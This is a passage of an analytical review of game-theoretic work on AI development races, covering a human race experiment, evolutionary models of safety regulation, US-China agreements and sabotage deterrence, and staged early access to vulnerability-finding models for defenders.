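The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never panic or misjudge the odds, but real people might. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people compete for money in a simple race, each playing a company developing a new technology.

### The race and its payoffs

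In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also pays points, shown here for the row player and then the column player:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has gone further then wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) times the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20%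 chance of a setback.

If both players make the same choice in every round, their expected totals are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. The other two rows are stag hunts. At 60%, a player should choose Safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do so, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough. A player who calculated this way would be far more careful at 90% than at 60%.

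### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific for all versions of the experiment, and 340 finished.

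The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. With samples of this size, the true difference could be about six percentage points in either direction, but a large effect is very unlikely. The choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play either.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing how people played the other two. Unsafe play was higher there, at 64.0%, and the difference from each of the other versions was statistically significant in a simple comparison. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the averages and test statistics agree.) However, the three versions ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players at 10%, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. A regression that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk found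 no clear difference between the versions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that raising a low risk makes people more careful, and it gives no sign that raising a high risk does.

### Patterns found afterwards

After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other explanations of Unsafe play. Such exploratory findings need confirming in a new experiment, because researchers who try enough comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

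The clearest pattern is that players followed their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. The estimated size of this effect depends on the method. Among players whose own last choice was Safe, the odds ratio is 1.9 in the main regression. It is 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in the type of regression the researchers originally planned, which gives each pair its own baseline.

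Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing it later, although this link weakened when the regression included the previous round's choices.

The evidence on falling behind is less solid than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is only just significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, each step of lead instead raised the estimated odds by about 19%.

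A player who is behind may also choose Unsafe for reasons other than fear of losing. The setback can hit only a player who wins or ties, so Unsafe choices carry no penalty for a player who goes on to lose. The one-off race of Armstrong and colleagues gives weak teams a similar reason to gamble. An experiment with a computer rival that chose its moves at random could test whether a rival's choice or a lead causes the change in behaviour.

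### Populations that copy success

Evolutionary game theory replaces the calculating player with a population of imitators. Each member follows a fixed strategy and earns its payoff by playing against the others. Members then compare results, and strategies that earn more win more imitators. In the version that researchers use for AI races, a player who compares results with another adopts the other's strategy with probability

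1/[1 + exp(−βd)]

where d is how much more the other player earns and β is how strongly earnings influence copying. If β is 0.1 and the other player earns 10 more, the chance is 73%. If the other earns 10 less, it is 27%. Now and then a player tries a strategy at random. The modeller calculates how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. In a large population with two strategies, the one that spreads more easily is the one that earns more against an even mixture of both.

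*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a race for a large prize. Some players always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and conditional players start with Safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe players advance s times as fast but lose everything with probability p.

With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 safe rounds, s = 1.5 and p = 60%, two Safe players earn 50 each per round and two Unsafe players earn 30 each, ignoring the small payments made along the way. When a Safe player meets an Unsafe one, the Unsafe player earns 60 and the Safe player earns nothing. In an evenly mixed population, Unsafe players therefore average 45 and Safe players 25, so Unsafe spreads until everyone earns 30 instead of the 50 they would earn if all played Safe.

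In general, players as a group do better with Safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, but Safe spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, this gives three zones:

| Chance of a setback | What spreads | What earns the group most | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers earnings |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Raises earnings |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

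With five teams instead of two, the middle zone extends to 94%, because one Unsafe team is enough to beat all the careful ones.

Conditional players do not shrink the middle zone, because by the time they respond, an Unsafe rival is already ahead and will take the whole prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race in response can deter a rival because profits continue throughout and a short lead is worth little.

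If the race is very long, the payments along the way matter more than the prize, and players can be more cautious than is best for the group's earnings. Suppose each round pays a total of 4, Safe costs 1 and nobody detects Unsafe play. Conditional players do better than Unsafe ones when the risk is above 25%, but the group would earn more from Unsafe up to a risk of 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator may need to encourage risk-taking in such cases.

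That conclusion counts only the developers' earnings, so "harmful" regulation means regulation that reduces them. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback takes away some or all of a Safe rival's earnings, and the zones in the short race stayed the same. But a Safe player who has lost a short race has earned almost nothing, so the setback can take little away. Neither version includes harm to the public. Including it would make safety worth enforcing at much lower risks.

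### Sanctions, rewards and voluntary promises

A regulator who cannot measure the risk does not know which zone a race is in. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let Safe players slow Unsafe rivals by giving up some of their own speed. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both players completely, punishers can become established throughout the middle zone. Punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses Unsafe play in the low-risk zone, which counts as a loss in the model.

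Rewards avoid that problem but are usually weaker. A player can give up some speed to help a Safe partner go faster. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the receiver gains 3, players who reward others do better than Unsafe players when the risk is above 44%, whereas ordinary Safe players do so only above 78%. Rewarding players remain rare because Safe players who accept rewards without giving any do even better, but they help Safe play spread. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

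Voluntary promises may work better than either. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two players who can agree beforehand to play Safe, where only someone who signs and then cheats is punished. Players who openly refuse are free to race, but those willing to sign will usually race against them too, so refusers don't win easily. When the risk is low, open refusers take over. In much of the middle zone, the most successful players sign, keep their word and punish cheats. The regulator does not have to know the risk, because players choose for themselves whether to sign.

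A voluntary agreement works only if cheating is visible in time to punish it. If the penalty is weak compared with what the punisher loses by imposing it, players who sign and cheat can survive. Letting developers refuse to sign is also much less attractive when the danger falls on outsiders, because developers may all prefer to race at a risk the public would reject.

### Does greater danger produce restraint?

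In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard rules out racing as an equilibrium, and the imitators of Han and colleagues also turn to Safe once the risk is high enough. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of their own experiment, adding a fourth type of player who starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give its predictions when earnings strongly influence copying:

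| Maximum risk | Unsafe play predicted | Unsafe play observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

People were more careful than the model at the two lower risks and far less careful at the highest one.

The predicted collapse at 90% comes partly from an odd feature of the rules. A conditional player who meets an Unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. This player loses the race but escapes the setback, and expects 16.6 points. Matching the rival from the start would bring a tie worth only 6.8. Losing on purpose therefore makes sense, though it would not if a rival's accident could destroy everyone. Always playing Safe is never an equilibrium in this model, even at 90%, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, this exposes the rival to only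 a 10% risk of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han get closer to the observed figures by making imitation depend only weakly on earnings and adding more random changes of strategy. This is a weak test of the theory, because adding noise moves any prediction towards what it would be if the four strategies were equally common. Exactly half of all choices would then be Unsafe at every level of risk, which is close to the 56% observed.

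The comparison is also a somewhat unfair test of the model, which describes a population whose members have copied one another for a long time. Each participant played one race against one rival and had little chance to learn. Their behaviour may therefore be a better guide to a first race than to later ones, which is relevant because a race to transformative AI might happen only once.

### From online players to firms and states

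The race prize was £2, and total bonuses could not exceed £5. Someone playing for such sums may choose Unsafe out of curiosity, or not bother to work out the odds. Companies have analysts and much more to lose, so they might respond more strongly to risk, though their investors and competing departments could make them either more or less cautious. The participants averaged 28 years of age and played alone for about 20 minutes, without colleagues to consult or a reputation to protect. These results can suggest how people react to a rival, but we cannot use them to estimate how often a company or government would neglect safety.

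The private risk is a more serious limitation. In the experiment, a rival's Unsafe play threatens a player's prize but never puts that player in more danger. In a race that could end in a shared catastrophe, a rival's unsafe play would also endanger the player. People might then hold back because they could hurt others, or race because they expect the danger whatever they do, as in Tan's deployment game. The experiment cannot show which reaction would be stronger. The players also had no way to talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work.

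Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. But every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Some participants may have chosen Unsafe for its higher payment in every round. The evolutionary models have a similar gap. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), most of them assume the winner takes everything and leave out the social setting in which developers work.

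Language models are not yet a good substitute for larger human samples. When Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same race, the models' average rates of Unsafe play in the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. Each model's play also varied less than the human group's. In a separate test, a small model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time, so a sensible-looking choice does not show that a model has understood the game.

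## Agreements and threats between states

No higher authority can enforce an agreement between the United States and China to slow down, as a government could for two companies, so the agreement itself has to make cheating unattractive. How hard that is depends on which game describes the two countries' incentives.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Suppose each country either races to build superintelligence or holds back. A country that wins the race safely gets W and the loser gets L, which may be negative. With probability p, the winner's system instead causes a catastrophe that costs both countries D. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If neither does, both get 0. The US payoff comes first in each cell:

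| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | (1 − p)L − pD, (1 − p)W − pD |
| **US races** | (1 − p)W − pD, (1 − p)L − pD | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pD for each |

If China holds back, racing is better for the United States only while (1 − p)W is more than pD. Racing therefore stops being the best reply to restraint at

p* = W/(W + D)

p* is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing does not affect p*, because a country cannot lose to a rival that is holding back.

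With W at 10, L at −10 and D at 90, the payoffs are:

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Impossible |
| 12% | −2 | −10.8 | −19.6 | 81% |
| 20% | −10 | −18 | −26 | 44% |
| 50% | −40 | −45 | −50 | 11% |

The last column shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should hold back too. At a 5% risk the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a country should not hold back however much it trusts its rival. The other rows are stag hunts. The fear of losing does not affect p*, but it raises the confidence needed. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, the confidence needed at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 80%.

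Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion for the research organisation RAND, but they assume that one country is certain to build AGI. Holding back then means developing it at a normal pace, and accelerating means giving less attention to safety. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)G > c

where G is how much more the first country gets than the second, x is the chance that a country at normal pace beats one that accelerates, and c is the cost to each country of the extra danger. If G is 80 and x is 30%, the left side is 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16 and can sustain restraint if it is above.

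Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 10, both start at normal pace, and each will accelerate permanently once it sees the other do so. If the returns from ordinary AI are the same whatever they choose, restraint is stable under their formula as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5%. If c is 2, the limit is 12.5%. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, unless detection also gets faster.

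*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a later, more pessimistic RAND model. In the model's first version, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but they sabotage each other instead. New weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

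The dispute over which game the countries are playing is therefore mostly about how large the danger is compared with the prize. As with Fudenberg and Koh's firms, both governments also have to agree on the danger, because one that thinks it is low will race whatever its rival does.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing can accept that it is dangerous. If the rival is certain to race, racing is the better choice in the table at every risk below 100%. At a 20% risk, a country that races expects −18 and one that holds back expects −26, because holding back gives up the prize without preventing the catastrophe. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places the United States and China in Tan's "suicide region", because each fears defeat by the other more than it fears a catastrophe.

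The argument is strongest if the winner's lead is decisive and permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct it from four premises before attacking it:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country.
- A country's security depends on who gains that advantage.
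- A rival is already racing or probably will.

If AI can speed up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing down would delay their work too. A country that trusts its own developers more than its rival's has a further reason to race, as in Tan's model. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could even make relations between the great powers more stable.

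### The case against, premise by premise

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AGI may come soon, but they doubt that arriving first would be decisive. A system might dominate rivals far behind it but not one only slightly behind. A trailing rival could also steal the leader's model. They put the leading companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the top level protects against a determined state. A very fast "intelligence explosion" might produce a large lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system.

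On the third premise, they reply that even a country whose AGI obeys it could face misuse, a preventive attack by a frightened rival, or a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Winning may therefore be worth less than W suggests. They also think the race could make nuclear war more likely, for example if AI made it easier to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

They reject the fourth premise outright. In 2025, they argued that states did not appear to be racing, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. That evidence could soon be out of date, and they cite an American action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Their more lasting point is that a state that races can create the rival it wants to defeat, because it convinces the other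 side that restraint is hopeless.

A race that doubles the speed of development halves the time safety researchers have with each generation of systems. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails one.

They summarise the argument in four versions of a payoff table, changing one outcome at a time:

| Version | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
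|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are meant to show only the order of the outcomes. In the third version, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Holding back becomes the better choice only in the fourth version, and only if the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back too. The case against racing therefore depends on cooperation being worth a good deal in itself.

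Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. The answer depends partly on whether two racers are more dangerous than one, as they would be if competition made both cut back on safety. Suppose that in the first set of payoffs one racer brings a 20% chance of catastrophe. Joining the race is then worthwhile only if the chance stays below about 29%. But if losing were as bad as a catastrophe, a country should join no matter how much danger that added. Much of the disagreement depends on whether defeat by a rival state is comparable to extinction.

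### What an agreement has to provide

Verification may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma cheating also has to carry a penalty. At a 5% risk, the payoff from racing alone is 5 higher than from mutual restraint, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be above 10. It also has to take effect before the cheat wins, since nobody could impose sanctions on a country with a decisive advantage.

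*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of calculations developers may use to train a system. Inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance, and people could keep using existing AI. This approach is attractive because chips are easier to monitor than ideas. But as algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability, so a fixed limit gradually becomes less safe. Inspections could also expose commercial or military secrets.

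Both countries have to gain as well, which is harder if one is ahead. With the payoffs used above, a country that has an 80% chance of winning prefers a race to mutual restraint if the chance of catastrophe is below about 6%. Its rival always prefers restraint. Sharing the eventual benefits helps. If restraint leads to a safe system later that is worth V to each country, racing stops being the best reply to restraint at

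p* = (W − V)/(W + D)

With V at 5, this is 5% instead of 10%.

A government would keep an agreement mainly by regulating its own companies, so its domestic rules depend partly on what it expects a foreign rival to do. At a 20% risk, a government should restrain its companies if it thinks the rival is 60% likely to hold back, but not if it thinks the chance is 40%. Companies therefore have an interest in making the rival look unlikely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying they would hurt the United States in a race with China.

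### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might also stop a rival without an agreement, by threatening to wreck the rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then strikes on its data centres.

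Suppose that an American bid, if nobody stops it, is worth 10 to the United States and −10 to China. Sabotage leaves China with −1 and the United States with −2. The United States can then back down or retaliate, which starts a war worth −50 to each side. It would back down, because −2 is better than −50. China would therefore sabotage the bid, because −1 is better than −10, and the United States does better not to bid. China's threat of sabotage is worth carrying out, unlike the threat of war in the territorial dispute described earlier.

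The threat of sabotage works only if China can detect the bid in time. If China detects and stops a bid with probability v, the United States expects a payoff of 10(1 − v) − 2v from trying, so v has to be above 83% to deter it. If sabotage left the United States with a payoff of −10 instead of −2, v would only have to be above 50%. A harsher attack can make up for poor detection, but it is also more likely to start a war. China should carry out the sabotage only if it thinks the chance of war is below about 18%.

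Sabotage by mistake could also start a war. If there is a 5% chance each year that one country mistakenly sabotages harmless work, and a 10% chance that such an attack leads to war, the chance of an accidental war over ten years is about 5%.

Critics doubt that the threat is credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI will improve cyber defences until missiles are the only option left. They also expect deterrence to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed large data centres.

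Another objection is that no single step marks the start of a bid, so a country could advance a little at a time without provoking an attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews the critics and a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, and gives two answers. An unclear limit can still deter, as when Russia does not know exactly which flights into NATO airspace would be shot down. A country can also start with minor sabotage to show where its limits are. On whether the threat of attack is credible, Delaney notes that AI chips are concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to attack.

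Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down if that happened. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. This figure may understate the effect of deterrence, since a threat that worked perfectly would never lead to sabotage. The three estimates are also personal judgments, and small changes in each would compound.

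Delaney suggests that anyone who favours deterrence should build data centres in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor the work and sabotage the data centres without killing many people. But weaker security would also help thieves, including ones less cautious than the Chinese government.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) combines an agreement with a threat. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's forecasters call the scenario "Plan A" because it describes what they think should happen, not what they expect. Axios' *First look* reported the proposal in July 2026.

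The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both could inspect. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the forecasters think inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. The countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability, pause at roughly the level of the most gifted people, and use AI systems at that level to solve the remaining safety problems.

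China would gain because it is behind and the agreement guarantees a tie. The United States would give up its lead in return for safety and a share of very fast economic growth. Alexander accepts that the arrangement could not last forever. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish within about a decade instead of stopping AI indefinitely.

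To discourage cheating under Plan A, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. Forethought is broadly sympathetic to the plan, but its *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that these threats would have to work extremely quickly. Computing power under the plan grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the forecasters estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation might be too late.

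Forethought's more serious doubt is whether a country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. Both countries keep some chips in storage, but the United States has most of them, so China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and the damage would extend to most of both economies.

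Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous China thinks a race would be. With the earlier payoffs, suppose China would have a 25% chance of winning if it raced from behind, and mutual destruction would end the race with a loss of 30 for each country. Destruction is then the better choice only if China puts the risk of catastrophe above about 29%. A new leader who thought the risk was 10% would not carry out the threat, and the United States might guess this. Destruction would achieve even less if the cheating country had already copied its models elsewhere.

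Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. Neither country could then back down, but a false alarm could ruin both before anyone checked it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerable data centres might tempt a country to strike first even without automation. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because each side's missiles can survive an attack and strike back.

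*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan describes inspection and destruction in detail but barely explains how the two governments would make joint decisions. This gap matters because they would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the capability limit, and a deadlock could end the agreement even if neither government cheated.

Forethought leans towards first stopping the growth in chips and letting software improve slowly, rather than the reverse. If the agreement broke down, any intelligence explosion that followed would be slower, and the agreement would depend less on a threat of mass destruction. But software is easier to steal than chips, and systems that get more from fewer chips may be harder to understand. If this approach failed, the countries could still switch to building more chips. Switching from the reverse approach would be harder, because few governments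 would agree to destroy data centres and factories that they had spent ten years building.

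## Giving defenders access before everyone else

An AI model that can find software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Its developer therefore has to decide whether to release it and, if so, who gets it first. Under staged access, selected users get a model before others do. In cybersecurity, these would be the firms that maintain important software, which could fix its flaws before attackers had the same tool. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whether AI helps attackers or defenders more will depend partly on choices about access.

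Defenders need a head start because their work takes longer. They have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one working attack. The software industry has traditionally given defenders time by keeping new flaws secret. Researchers who find one tell the software's maker and commonly wait 90 days before publishing the details. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI undermines this arrangement because attackers with a capable model can find the same flaw themselves. Defenders would then need access to the model before attackers get it.

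### Three staged releases

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months. It gave the two largest versions to selected partners in AI research and security before releasing them to everyone, so it staged the release by both how powerful the model was and who could use it.

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview only by limiting who could use it. On April 7, 2026, it gave the model to eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic let in about 150 more organisations in June. In October it moved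 the members into a programme with three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

In the third case, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the request of the US government, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. The Stack put the number at 20. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, although the government had to approve the customers (Washenko, 2026). The public rollout began on July 9 (Quartz, 2026), 13 days after the limited release. The delay was meant to give federal agencies time to evaluate the models. It would not have been long enough for defenders to repair much, since software firms take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw.

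### A race between repair and attack

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a laboratory moves first by committing to a window of W weeks. Defenders get the new model immediately and attackers get it when the window ends. If W is zero, the release is public from the start. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, under which neither side gets the model.

A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three flaws for 48 weeks. Each week, each of them tries one step on one flaw, and the chance of success depends on the model they have:

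| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 29% | 37% |
| Prepare an attack | 14% | 26% |

Sending out a tested patch takes one more week, and users need another nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker can also work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it repairs. Once an attack is ready, it does one unit of damage a week, multiplied by the share of users who are still unprotected.

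A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving out attacks based on patches, gives these average times:

| Who has Mythos | Defender sends out a patch | Attacker is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Everyone | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving Mythos to everyone saves the defender three weeks and the attacker more than four and a half, so the defender falls further behind. Giving it only to the defender moves the defender from a week and a half behind to about a week and a half ahead.

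The full two-flaw game gives similar results. When both sides move up together from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender has Mythos and the attacker stays one generation behind, the defender's welfare is −9.47. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities rather than the level they share.

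The defender's longer list of steps, which they give as the reason, only partly explains this. With the rates they give for GPT-4o, the defender would send out a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would be ready after 39, so the defender would usually finish first despite having more to do. Attackers pull ahead because, in these estimates, later models improved much more at preparing attacks than at writing and testing patches. If future models improved faster at testing, a simultaneous release could help defenders.

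### What the laboratory chooses

The laboratory's payoff is

U = u − cℓ

where u is the defender's welfare, c is the weekly cost of holding the model back, and ℓ is the number of weeks for which attackers do not have it. The laboratory extends the window until another week costs more than the protection it adds.

If c is 0.05 and there are two flaws, the best early-access window for Mythos is 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, this window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and costs the laboratory 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, for a net gain of 2.28. An embargo costs 2.4 and gives the defender no head start.

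To allow for uncertainty about the models' capabilities, Landolt and colleagues also solved the game 150 times for each of four releases, with a single flaw and slightly different success rates each time:

| Older and newer model | How often a head start was best | Median window | Fewer attacks than under public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
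| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

Within the model, the case for some head start is therefore fairly robust, but the length of the window is not. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the losses from delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one at which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. The best window for Mythos also doubles from 12 weeks to 24 when the number of flaws goes from one to two, and Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands.

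The success rates are weak evidence too. They come from five simulated experts, all played by one language model, GPT-5.1, which estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results. The five are likely to share the model's mistakes, so the spread of their answers probably understates the uncertainty. The rate for Mythos also looks wrong, because it implies that attackers need more than three weeks to work backwards from a patch, while Landolt and colleagues write that they now need hours. They accept that the conversion from rounds to calendar time is approximate, and claim to have found a good strategy, not a precise duration.

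The sensitivity analysis may be more useful than the window itself. It shows that the defender's welfare depends most on how quickly defenders can write and test patches. Paying for more testing could do as much good as a longer delay, without keeping the model from anyone.

The laboratory in this game also cares about all the damage to the defender, but a real company bears only some of it. A company that counted less than about a third of the defender's gain would do worse with a 24-week window than with immediate release, though a shorter window might still be better than none. The game also leaves out competitors, who could take the laboratory's customers while it waits. The preemption models suggest that competition would put a lot of pressure on a real company to shorten the window.

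### What happened under Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing provides some empirical evidence. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix flaws that others reported.

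The data show that publishing many more flaws did not lead to more attacks, which had been a serious worry, but they do not show that attacks became rarer. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the American firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and this share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing it with that of other large firms outside China. The share can fall even if no attacks are prevented. For example, it halves if disclosures double and the number of exploited flaws stays the same.

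One result in Mosk's data does suggest that defenders got ahead. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%. One would expect this if Mythos was finding flaws that attackers had not yet found, though the same arithmetic affects this figure.

*The Oracle's Gambit* leaves out the response of independent researchers, whom large software firms pay for each flaw they report. These researchers did not have Mythos. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software. So some of the benefit reached firms without access, because researchers moved to code that Mythos had not searched.

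Mosk's comparison has limits. Anthropic chose firms whose software is unusually important. The Chinese firms had their own AI tools, so the estimates measure Mythos's advantage over weaker models. Mosk can also see when a firm published a fix but not when its customers installed it, and slow installation accounts for much of the damage in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

### Making defenders use the time

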